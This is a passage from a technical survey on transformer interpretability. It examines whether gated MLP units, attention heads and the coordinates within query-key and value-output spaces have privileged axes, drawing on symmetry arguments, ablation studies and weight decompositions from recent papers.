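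The researchers picked this single unit for its clear connection to a token, and the labels are based on a few strong examples, which can make a unit look more coherent than it is. The example is more useful for showing that averaging over the four cases, or inspecting only the extremes, can hide a pattern.

### What happens when the gate is off

SiLU is never exactly zero for a finite negative input. Its minimum is about −0.28, at an input of −1.28. As the input becomes more negative, the output rises back towards zero, reaching −0.03 at −5. GELU has a shallower minimum of −0.17 near −0.75. In a plain MLP, this small negative range tightly limits a neuron's activation when its input is negative. A gated unit has no such limit because its linear value has no fixed bound. To reach an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate input, unit 9,634 needs a linear value with an absolute value of at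 least 5.7.

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on this range. For each gate vector in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they measured how far the distribution of gate inputs was from a Gaussian, using the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, times how far it has to move. In each layer, they took the units with the least Gaussian gate inputs and replaced all negative gate inputs with zero. This removes a unit's output when its gate input is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

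Treating 2% of the units this way doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and 5% doubled it in Qwen. Perplexity is a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Making the same change to as many random units did far less damage. When Kong and colleagues started from the most Gaussian units instead, they had to alter about 35% of the units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen to match the effect of altering the least Gaussian 1%.

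The two interventions also harmed different abilities. Altering the least Gaussian 1% caused large drops on tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The control with matched perplexity left grammar largely intact but did more harm on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. It raised Llama's error rate on them by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the 1% intervention.

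So a small group of units carries grammatical information in the off state, and a description of those units that ignores it will be incomplete. For a typical unit, the off state may matter little on its own, since altering a random 1% of units had only a small effect. But the experiment doesn't distinguish between positive and negative linear values, so it doesn't show which of the two off cases in the table carries the grammatical information.

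### Six classes of gated unit

The weights alone constrain what a unit can do. Gerstner and Schütze also study units through the cosine similarities between their weight vectors. Flipping the signs of both u and d reverses cos(g, u) and cos(g, d) but not cos(u, d), so only cos(u, d) has a meaningful sign by itself. When the gate is on, the unit strengthens the component of x along u if cos(u, d) is positive and weakens it if cos(u, d) is negative.

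They classified each unit by whether its down vector is roughly parallel to its up vector, its gate vector, both or neither, with a cutoff of about 0.5 on the absolute value of the cosine. They applied this to 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi. The shares below are for the 352,256 units of OLMo-7B and include units they marked as atypical of their class.

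| Class | cos(u, d) | cos(g, d) | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Strongly positive | Strong, either sign | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Strongly positive | Weak | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Strongly negative | Strong, either sign | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Strongly negative | Weak | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Weak | Strong, either sign | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Weak | Weak | 54.6% |

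A conditional enrichment unit amplifies one direction when it detects something else along its gate vector. A proportional change unit writes along the direction its gate reads, by an amount proportional to something else. An orthogonal output unit writes in a direction that differs from both directions it reads.

The mix of unit classes changes with depth. In the Llama model, a quarter of all units fall outside the orthogonal output class, and the share rises to as much as half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these units are conditional enrichment units. In the late layers, relatively few units fall outside that class, and those are often proportional change or depletion units. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models, and some models also have many conditional depletion units in their middle-to-late layers. Older models may differ, since Gurnee and colleagues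 found depletion-like neurons mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, which has no gates.

These alignments are too strong to be due to chance, since two random directions in OLMo's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, far below the cutoff. But a high average cosine within a layer would not show that the unit axes are special. If we mixed a layer's up vectors and down vectors with the same random rotation, each mixed pair would have a cosine close to the layer's average, assuming the vectors have similar lengths, and the differences between units would mostly disappear. The many outliers that Gerstner and Schütze found in almost every layer are therefore better evidence than the average that the unit axes are special.

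In most units, the gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular, but they may still respond to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each is at 45 degrees to (1, 1). A ReGLU unit is positive on half of the plane if g and u are both (1, 0), but only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive if g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it allows more precise detection. For instance, one conditional enrichment unit in OLMo promotes "well" when both its gate and up vectors detect that "well" is already a likely continuation, as after "Oh".

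They selected such examples from the last layers and expected them to be interpretable, and they acknowledge that this could be cherry-picking. They also proposed that conditional enrichment units in early-middle layers add related information to the model's representation of a concept, and that depletion units in late layers remove information that the prediction doesn't need. They left the ablation experiments that could test this to future work. The experiments by Kong and colleagues don't test these roles either, because they selected units by the distribution of their gate inputs and did not compare the six classes. The classes reliably describe weight geometry, but their proposed roles remain hypotheses.

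### Bilinear layers as the limiting case

For small inputs, SiLU(t) is close to t/2. If we multiply a SwiGLU unit's gate vector by a small number ε and its up vector by 2/ε, its activation approaches (g · x)(u · x), the activation of a bilinear unit. With ε = 0.01, a gate input of 2 and a linear value of 3, the rescaled unit gives 6.06, while the bilinear unit gives exactly 6. A SwiGLU unit also behaves like a bilinear unit when its gate input is large and positive, because SiLU(t) is then close to t.

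Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, starts from a symmetric unit that computes σ((g · x)(u · x)), in which g and u act like a query and a key applied to the same token. The output stays the same if g and u are exchanged, or if one is multiplied by a number and the other divided by it. A standard gated unit breaks this symmetry by applying σ to only one factor. Exchanging g and u then changes the output unless σ is linear, with σ(t) = ct. Rescaling the two vectors in opposite directions also changes the output for SiLU and GELU, but not for ReLU if the scaling factor is positive.

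How much the output changes when the gate input and the linear value are exchanged depends heavily on the input. A gate input of 2 and a linear value of 3 give 5.28, and exchanging them gives 5.72. A gate input of 2 and a linear value of −3 give −5.28, while exchanging them gives only −0.28. Which factor we call the condition and which the message therefore matters when their signs differ, but makes little difference when both are positive, as in double checking. Breslow suggests that the broken symmetry might help explain why gated MLPs work well, but the paper is a short preprint without experiments, and the idea is untested.

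Without an activation function, the layer's output is a quadratic function of x, which makes another analysis possible. Choose an output direction r, such as the unembedding direction of one token. The layer's output along r is

Σ_i (r · d_i)(g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix that we can calculate directly from the weights. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_j with real eigenvalues λ_j, so the same output equals Σ_j λ_j(v_j · x)². Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no interactions between them.

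For example, a single unit with g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and r · d = 1 computes x₁x₂. Its matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For x = (3, 1), the eigenvectors contribute 4 and −1, which sum to the unit's output of 3 × 1 = 3. Each contribution is the eigenvalue times the square of the eigenvector's dot product with x, so the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and the eigenvalue's sign determines whether the contribution raises or lowers the output.

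*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) presented this method and emphasised that it reproduces the layer's computation exactly. Pearce and colleagues applied it to small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the digit in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

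They also tested the method on a task with a known answer, in which a model classified images by whether they resembled a target image or its negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed that similarity. In a language model, they traced a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the next token after a negation such as "not". That analysis did not use the weights alone, because its input and output features came from sparse dictionaries.

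### Whether bilinear units still have special axes

A bilinear layer, where σ is the identity, doesn't always privilege its units. Suppose two units compute x₁² and x₂² and have the same down vector. Their sum is the squared length of (x₁, x₂), so we can rotate both pairs of reading vectors together by any angle without changing the output. The derivation at the start of this section also holds when σ is the identity, but it doesn't account for this rotation because it assumed that the gate inputs and linear values can vary independently, whereas both come from the same x.

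In this case, SiLU prevents the rotation that the product alone would allow. With x = (2, 0), the activations of two such SwiGLU units sum to 3.52. Rotating their reading vectors by 45 degrees changes the sum to 3.22.

For one output direction, many different sets of products add up to the same Q, so the units of a bilinear layer have no special status, and the eigenvectors are often more convenient. But the eigenvectors change with the output direction, while the layer uses the same units for every output. Requiring a replacement set to do the same leaves far fewer alternatives. If the down vectors are linearly independent, the activations of any equally large replacement set must be weighted sums of the original activations, and each must also be a product of two linear functions of x. A sum of two products generally cannot be rewritten as a single product when the four reading vectors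 are linearly independent. The units are therefore unique, up to order, scale and the exchange of g and u, as long as no weighted sum of two or more of their products reduces to a single product.

Full-sized layers have more units than output dimensions, so their down vectors cannot be linearly independent and this argument doesn't settle the question. A parameter count suggests that alternative sets of units are still rare. A bilinear layer with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 176 million weights, but a quadratic function from 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 34 billion coefficients, and a second set of 14,336 units would have to match all of them. An accidental match is therefore unlikely, but the count treats weights as random, and trained weights may contain regularities.

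## Attention heads as separate blocks

The main nonlinearity in an attention block is the softmax, which each head applies to its own scores. No activation function acts on single coordinates. The architecture therefore singles out groups of coordinates, one per head, but the choice of axes within each group is largely arbitrary.

### One output matrix, written as a sum

At position t, head i gives weight a_i(t, s) to each position s and computes the average

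z_i(t) = Σ_s a_i(t, s) W_V^i x_s.

Most implementations stack these averages into one long vector z(t) and multiply it by a single matrix W_O. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads with 128 coordinates each give a stack of 4,096. The single matrix makes it look as if the heads blend together, but we can cut its columns into blocks W_O^1, W_O^2 and so on, one for each head's part of the stack. Multiplying each block by its own part and adding the results gives the same vector:

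W_O z(t) = Σ_i W_O^i z_i(t) = Σ_i Σ_s a_i(t, s) W_O^i W_V^i x_s.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) follows the same steps before working out the layer's symmetries. Each head adds its own term to the residual stream, and no other head in the layer affects that term. Researchers can therefore remove a head by deleting its term without changing the rest of the layer's output, although the outputs of later layers may change.

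### Why mixing coordinates across heads fails

Suppose two heads have one value coordinate each, and head 1 attends only to token A while head 2 attends only to token B. Token A has values (1, 0), with 1 for head 1 and 0 for head 2, and token B has values (0, 0). Head 1 outputs 1 from A and head 2 outputs 0 from B, so their stacked output is (1, 0).

If we rotate each token's pair of values by 45 degrees anticlockwise before the heads average them, token A's values become (0.71, 0.71) and token B's stay at (0, 0). Head 1 takes the first coordinate from A and head 2 takes the second from B, so their stacked output is (0.71, 0). Rotating it back gives (0.5, −0.5), not the unrotated result of (1, 0).

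No other output matrix can repair this. If token A had the values (0, −1), the stack without the rotation would be (0, 0), because head 1 picks up 0 from A and head 2 picks up 0 from B. With the rotation, A's values become (0.71, −0.71) and the stack is again (0.71, 0). The output matrix would therefore have to turn (0.71, 0) into (1, 0) in one case and (0, 0) in the other. To recover both heads' original values, we would need each rotated coordinate averaged separately with each head's attention weights, but each head averages its coordinate only with its own weights.

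The general argument is short. Leave the attention patterns in place, and insert a matrix M into the stacked values, where the block M_ij sends head j's values to head i. Suppose that a matrix C⁻¹ after the averaging cancels M. If only head j has a nonzero value, and only at position s, this requires

a_i(t, s) M_ij = a_j(t, s) C_ij.

This must hold for every s. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so adding the equations over all positions gives M_ij = C_ij, and therefore (a_i(t, s) − a_j(t, s)) M_ij = 0. Either M_ij is zero, so no values pass from head j to head i, or the two heads have identical attention weights.

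Query and key coordinates can't be moved between heads either. Each head adds up the products of its own query and key coordinates before its softmax, so moving a coordinate to another head changes both heads' scores.

Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, count how many orderings this rules out in a small case. Two heads of width four have eight value coordinates, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Only 1,152 of these keep each head's coordinates together, and swapping a single coordinate between the heads changed the layer's output. They point out that an earlier method for representing networks as graphs left out which head each coordinate belongs to, so it treated some swaps between heads as harmless.

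### Reordering heads and merging identical ones

We can reorder attention heads without changing the layer's output if each head keeps its query, key, value and output matrices, because the layer sums the heads' contributions. Within a head, we can also change the value coordinates by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in that head's output matrix. Queries and keys have a similar freedom, which rotary position encoding restricts. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a neuron because both can be reordered, although a neuron can at most be rescaled, while a head's output space allows any invertible transformation.

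The derivation above varied the values but held the attention weights fixed, although both depend on the same x. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that covers the case where both vary, for attention without rotary encoding. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same product of query and key matrices. Two such layers compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering heads and changing coordinates within each head.

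Tran and colleagues also measured how far these freedoms separate trained models. They took image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, retrained the first attention layer from new random weights in separate runs, and averaged the weights of two runs. Averaging unaligned weights raises the loss. Matching the heads alone left about 62–91% of this rise, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also aligning the coordinates inside the matched heads left about 7–12%. Corresponding heads in two models may therefore still have completely different coordinates.

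Heads with identical attention patterns are the exception. They behave like one head with more value coordinates, and we can mix those coordinates freely. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes the reverse case, splitting one head into two with the same queries and keys. If the first produces 30% of the original output and the second produces 70%, the layer's output is unchanged, so layers with different numbers of heads can compute the same function.

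Two heads have exactly the same attention patterns only for a negligible set of weights, but nearly identical patterns may be more common. Some heads attend mostly to the first token of a sequence, a behaviour known as an attention sink. If two heads do this on the same inputs, mixing their values has little effect on the output for those inputs, though it would still change the output on other inputs.

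### Grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory during text generation, when a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only eight key-value heads, so each key-value head serves four query heads. The sum over heads becomes

Σ_g Σ_{i in g} Σ_s a_i(t, s) W_O^i W_V^g x_s,

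where g runs over the eight groups. Each query head still has its own softmax, so the averages of two heads stay separate even if they share their values.

Sharing keys and values makes the blocks within a group depend on one another. If we multiply W_V^g by an invertible matrix M, we have to multiply the output matrices of all four heads in the group by M⁻¹. The layer therefore has eight independent choices of value coordinates instead of 32. Likewise, changing the shared keys requires a matching change in four query matrices. We can reorder the groups, or the query heads within a group, but exchanging two heads from different groups would give each of them the wrong keys and values.

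The value coordinates still have no preferred axes, because M can be any invertible matrix. If we gave each query head its own copy of the shared matrices, the layer would become an ordinary one with the same outputs, and we could again change each head's basis separately. For interpretation, the main difference is that a label for a value direction applies to all four heads in the group. The model can still use that direction differently in each head, since each has its own attention pattern and output matrix.

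### Heads with identified jobs

The architecture separates the heads, but training doesn't necessarily give each one a single function. Induction heads are the best-known case where a function seems to belong to particular heads. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it, so that the position of "Potter" carries the information that "Harry" preceded it.

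The weights can help predict which heads do this, but the causal evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers remove a head's contribution and measure what the model can no longer do. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that removing induction heads substantially impairs the matching behaviour. They also measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. Five stood out, three of them in the same layer.

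If the boundaries between heads had no effect on training, we would not expect so few heads to dominate. But the behaviour still involves five heads rather than one, and ablation detects only the behaviour that the researcher measures. A head that is necessary for induction may do something else on text without repetitions.

Heads can also specialise by topic. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied how language models recall facts and found that each head involved seemed to specialise in just a few categories. It also found many heads that appeared to do the same thing on some subset of inputs, and questioned whether a head is the right unit to study.

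### Several jobs in one head, one job in several heads

He and colleagues note that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help with acronyms, copying, and choosing a number greater than an earlier one. *Beyond Components* (2025) split the weight matrices of individual heads into singular directions, which are perpendicular and ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. In one head, separate directions handled semantic separation, the salience of entities and the start of a sequence. He and colleagues also cite an inspection of every head in GPT-2 Small that, by their account, failed to interpret more than 90% of them.

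An attention head can do several jobs because its output has many dimensions. A head with 64 value coordinates can carry different information along different directions without superposition. The jobs must share an attention pattern on any given input, but that pattern can depend on which job is relevant in context.

Several heads can also perform one function together, because their outputs are added. Suppose head 1 splits its attention equally between tokens T and U. Head 2 splits its attention equally between U and a token whose value vector is zero, and writes with the opposite sign. The contributions from U cancel, so the pair passes on only the information from T. Neither head's attention pattern shows this by itself, and a researcher who looked only at head 1 would conclude that U matters as much as T.

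Attention superposition, as He and colleagues use the term, is the idea that a layer fits many small attention operations into fewer heads, so that one operation spans several heads and one head takes part in several operations. The evidence from toy models is mixed. He and colleagues cite a case that Jermyn and colleagues constructed in 2024, with five known operations stored in two heads, but a constructed example shows only that such an arrangement is possible. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that the researchers who proposed the idea in 2023 later decided that their own toy example did not quite qualify.

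*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reserves the term "superposition" for layers that spread operations across a smaller number of heads. By that definition, two heads that share one operation are not in superposition. Finding an operation spread across several heads is therefore weaker evidence of superposition than finding more operations than heads.

### Learned replacements for heads

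If heads are the wrong units, a learned decomposition might find better ones. He et al. built low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces a layer's heads with thousands of smaller units. Each unit's value is a single number per token, and the unit writes along a single direction in the residual stream. They trained Lorsa to reproduce the original layer's output using only the most active units at each position.

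| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 |

The units are less independent than these numbers suggest, because groups of them share queries and keys. He and colleagues had units share query-key spaces of the original size because reconstruction became much worse with small ones. As a result, Pythia's 6,000 units have only 96 distinct attention patterns per layer, and Llama's 32,000 have 256. The replacement layers also have eight times as many parameters as the originals.

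Many of the units perform narrow tasks. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", and it draws almost equally on two of the five original induction heads. In Llama, six units fetch the two numbers in the prompt "36+62=", three for each number. For the first number, one unit responds to values from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and a third to final digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three.

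He and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an explanation of each sampled unit and use it to predict the unit's behaviour. They compared the results with those for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 24 layer-by-layer tests. Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and tied in 15, so its units are about as easy to explain as SAE directions. The comparison did not include the original heads.

The researchers counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit's output in Pythia. About half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share of units that span several heads at about 25%, and they don't reconcile the two figures. The count has no equivalent of a rotation control, so we can't tell how many heads a unit would span if the boundaries between heads were irrelevant.

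Another of their experiments suggests that the original attention patterns are a reasonable starting point. Lorsa with freely trained queries and keys left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Fixing the queries and keys to those of the original heads raised this only to 12.4%. Units that each use one original head's pattern can therefore reproduce most of the output. Some jobs could still span heads, since several units could divide such a job.

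Most Lorsa units were also inactive, so much of the added capacity went unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) connects this to attention layer outputs occupying only some of the dimensions available to them. Initializing the units along the directions these outputs occupy sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved reconstruction.

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights instead of training a replacement layer. Their method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. It looks for pieces such that only a few are needed on any one token and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. A piece of the query matrix reads one direction in the residual stream and can write to the query spaces of all heads at once, so it need not belong to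 a single head.

An earlier version of this approach recovered a known mechanism in a toy model of induction. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports that the query and key matrices in both layers each needed only one piece, while the value matrix in the second layer needed 11. The computation of where to attend was therefore simple in this model, and most of the pieces affected what was copied.

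Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. Their version used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 per token. In the attention layer they studied most closely, the query and key pieces typically had nonzero weights in every head. They treat this as weak evidence that the heads share computation, because a nonzero weight may not affect the output.

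Their ablations are more convincing. One head in that layer looks like a standard previous-token head, because it gives most of its attention to the preceding token. But a single pair of query and key pieces gives recent tokens higher attention scores in several heads. Of the query pieces they tested, only this pair's greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed. Subtracting the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated this attention in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong, so labelling only the one head would miss part of the mechanism.

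Although the heads read a shared direction from the residual stream, they are still architecturally separate, because each computes its own attention scores, applies its own softmax and averages its own values.

The decomposition is only approximate. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71, and the sum of all the pieces has a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the pieces that the method marks as important for each token raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, a level the original model reached after about 8–12% of its training. The result also held up poorly against a search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but it remains unclear how closely these pieces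 match the units that the model uses.

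## Inside a head: the query-key and value-output spaces

Each attention head has its own query-key space, which sets its attention weights, and its own value-output space, which carries the attended information back to the residual stream. Both have only 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Neither space has an activation function acting on single coordinates, so we can change their bases far more freely than in an MLP layer. Newer models add rotary position encoding, query-key normalisation and output gates, each of which can remove some of that freedom.

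### The two freedoms of the plain head

Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score that position t gives to position s is

q_t · k_s = (W_Q x_t)ᵀ(W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_s.

Let A be any invertible matrix, and let A⁻ᵀ be the transpose of its inverse. If we replace W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with A⁻ᵀW_K, the middle of the product becomes W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K. The two inserted matrices cancel, so every score stays the same.

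Morrow (2026) proves this as a lemma in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* and shows that any biases must change along with the weights. Zhao and colleagues list the same symmetry. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) multiply queries and keys by the same matrix, so they allow only rotations and reflections. Rotations and reflections equal their own inverse transpose, so François and Ravera's result is a special case of Morrow's.

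For example, the query (1, 2) and the keys (3, 1) and (0, 2) give scores of 5 and 4. If A adds the query's second coordinate to its first, the query becomes (3, 2). The inverse transpose of A subtracts each key's first coordinate from its second, so the keys become (3, −2) and (0, 2). The scores are still 5 and 4, although the query's first coordinate has tripled.

The basis of the values can also be changed without affecting the head's output. Multiplying every value by an invertible matrix B multiplies their average by B too, so replacing W_O with W_O B⁻¹ restores the output, as Morrow also proves.

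Knowing that coordinate 17 of the query responds to French text therefore reveals little about the function a plain head computes. That coordinate is the dot product of the head's input with one row of W_Q, and a suitable A can replace that row with any nonzero weighted sum of the rows. These changes of basis preserve the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which determine everything else that stays the same. For queries and keys, this is because any two pairs of full-rank matrices with the same product are related by some invertible A.

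The freedom to choose A makes every coordinate arbitrary, even though A has few entries compared with the head's weights. A head in GPT-2 Small has 98,304 query and key weights, and A has 64² = 4,096 entries, about 4% as many. In Morrow's general formula, the share is 1/(2H) for a layer with H heads that divide the residual stream's width equally.

The zero point of the keys is also arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every key adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. Morrow concludes that key biases have no effect in a plain head.

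Lengths and angles within the space also depend on A. In the example above, the cosine similarity between the two keys changes from 0.32 to −0.55 while the scores stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. With KeyDiff, two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines can explain the head's computation, but they don't dispute that KeyDiff works.

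A trained model has one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. But they think any more general claim needs evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs.

Training may well remove some of the freedom in choosing a basis. Weight decay penalises stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match, but it doesn't distinguish between rotated versions, so it can favour certain lengths and angles but not particular axes. The optimiser is a more likely source of special axes. Morrow notes that plain gradients have no component along the directions in weight space that leave the head's output unchanged, whereas optimisers that add momentum or higher-order terms can move the weights along them.

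### Singular vectors of the products

The singular value decomposition gives axes that do not depend on the head's coordinates. It writes the query-key product as

W_QᵀW_K = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors, the v_i are too, and the singular values σ_i are positive. The score becomes Σ_i σ_i(u_i · x_t)(v_i · x_s). Each term multiplies what one direction detects at the querying position by what another detects at the attended position, and σ_i sets its strength. Applied to W_O W_V, the same decomposition gives pairs of directions in which the head reads along v_i and writes along u_i.

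This works only if we decompose the product. The singular vectors and values of W_Q alone change when we stretch the query space, and only the subspace of the residual stream that W_Q can read stays the same. Yao and colleagues likewise distinguish sound comparisons of heads, which use these subspaces, from comparisons of singular vectors inside a head's own space, which depend on that space's coordinates.

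Singular vectors are not necessarily meaningful, even though they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose a head matches French words with French words and German words with German words, equally strongly and along perpendicular directions. The two singular values are then equal, so the sum and difference of the French and German directions are as valid a pair of singular vectors as the directions themselves. If the singular values differ only slightly, small changes in the weights can mix the singular vectors. If the real features are not perpendicular, no choice of singular vectors can match them all.

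The vectors also depend on whether we first fold the preceding normalisation step's learned gains into W_Q and W_K. Folding them in is better, because larger gains with correspondingly smaller weights would give the same function. *Beyond Components* found different roles for different singular directions of one head, which suggests that these directions are worth inspecting. Showing that they are special would require comparing them with random directions in the same subspace.

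### Rotary encoding fixes planes, not axes

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different frequency ω_j for each pair. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs. In the original design, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models use RoPE, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Next keeps it in its full-attention layers.

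Because both vectors rotate, the score depends on the distance Δ between the tokens: it is q_tᵀR_Δ k_s, where R_Δ rotates pair j by ω_jΔ. We can now repeat the derivation. Multiply the queries by A. At distance zero, R_Δ is the identity, so the keys again need A⁻ᵀ. At distance one, the score is unchanged only if

AᵀR₁ = R₁Aᵀ.

So Aᵀ must commute with R₁, and hence also with R₁ + R₁⁻¹. The sines cancel in that sum, leaving a matrix that multiplies pair j by 2cos ω_j. If M is the block of Aᵀ that connects two different pairs i and j, then cos(ω_i)M = cos(ω_j)M. The frequencies all differ and lie between 0 and 1 radian, so their cosines differ and M must be zero, which means no change of basis can mix or swap two pairs.

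The only invertible matrices that commute with the rotation within a pair are a rotation times a scale. We can therefore rotate the query and key pairs by the same angle, and multiply one by a number while dividing the other by it. That leaves 128 free numbers per head instead of 16,384.

Bento (2026) states the same result in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. Tran and colleagues derive the symmetries of rotary attention from a more general theorem about when two layers compute the same function. According to *Power law graph attention* (2026), earlier work identified the allowed changes as the matrices that commute with the rotations.

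With RoPE, the architecture privileges 64 planes, one for each pair of coordinates that shares a frequency, but the axes within each plane are still arbitrary. In each plane, the head's function determines the angle between the query and key and the product of their lengths, but not the key's length alone. We could multiply one pair by 10 in every key and divide it by 10 in every query without changing the function, and that pair might then dominate all cosine similarities between keys. This is why Yao and colleagues extend their warning to models with RoPE.

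RoPE also complicates the singular-vector reading. The product W_QᵀW_K gives the score only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself. At other distances the relevant product is W_QᵀR_ΔW_K, which generally has different singular vectors. Adding the same vector to every key can also change the attention pattern under RoPE, because the vector is rotated according to each key's position and its contribution to a query's scores therefore varies between keys.

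### Query-key normalisation can fix the axes

Some models, such as Qwen3-Next, also normalise queries and keys before applying RoPE. The implementation in *qwen3 next*, part of the open-source library vLLM for running language models, divides each head's query by its root mean square and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain, then does the same for the key. The gain vector has one entry per head coordinate, and all heads in a layer share it.

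We can work out the allowed changes of basis from this order of operations. The division fixes the relative scale of the pairs inside W_Q, because stretching one pair there would increase the query's total length and make the division shrink all the others. After the division, we can still double both query gains in a pair and halve both key gains without changing the scores.

The gains can also fix the axes within a plane. We can still rotate a pair if both its coordinates have the same gain. But suppose the query gains are 2 and 1. They turn the pair (1, 0) into (2, 0), which has length 2. If we first rotate (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the gains turn it into (1.41, 0.71), which has length 1.58. RoPE preserves lengths, so it cannot undo this difference in length.

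Adjusting the gains as well doesn't help much. Let G be the diagonal matrix of original query gains in a pair, G′ the matrix of new gains, and P the rotation applied before the gains. For the scores to match at every distance, G′PG⁻¹ must be a rotation times a scale, which is the kind of change RoPE allows. If the two original gains differ in size, this works only when P is a multiple of a quarter turn, and an odd quarter turn also swaps the two gains. The same argument applies to the keys, so unequal gains on either side are enough to fix the axes. In Qwen3-Next, an odd quarter turn would have to be applied to every head at once because the heads share their gains.

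Whether the axes are special therefore depends on the learned gains. These normally start out equal, so the axes in each plane become special only if training makes the gains differ. A pair with gains of 1.00 and 1.01 technically has fixed axes, but rotating it would barely change the scores.

Qwen3-Next applies RoPE to only part of each query and key. Normalisation matters even more for the other coordinates, because without it any invertible mixing of them would cancel between query and key. If the products of their query and key gains all differ in size, normalisation allows only reorderings and sign flips.

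### Gates on the head's output

These changes don't affect values, which keep their full freedom with or without RoPE. A gate on the head's output can remove that freedom. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the output by a sigmoid function of the token's current, normalised residual-stream vector. A sigmoid returns a number between 0 and 1. An elementwise gate computes a separate number for each coordinate of the head, while a headwise gate uses one for the whole head.

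Qiu and colleagues point out that W_V and W_O merge into a single linear map in the plain head, and that the gate puts a nonlinearity between them. They don't discuss changes of basis, but we can derive how the gate affects them. A headwise gate g multiplies every coordinate by the same number, so gBz = B(gz) for any invertible matrix B. The output matrix can still absorb B⁻¹, so the value-output space has no special axes under a headwise gate.

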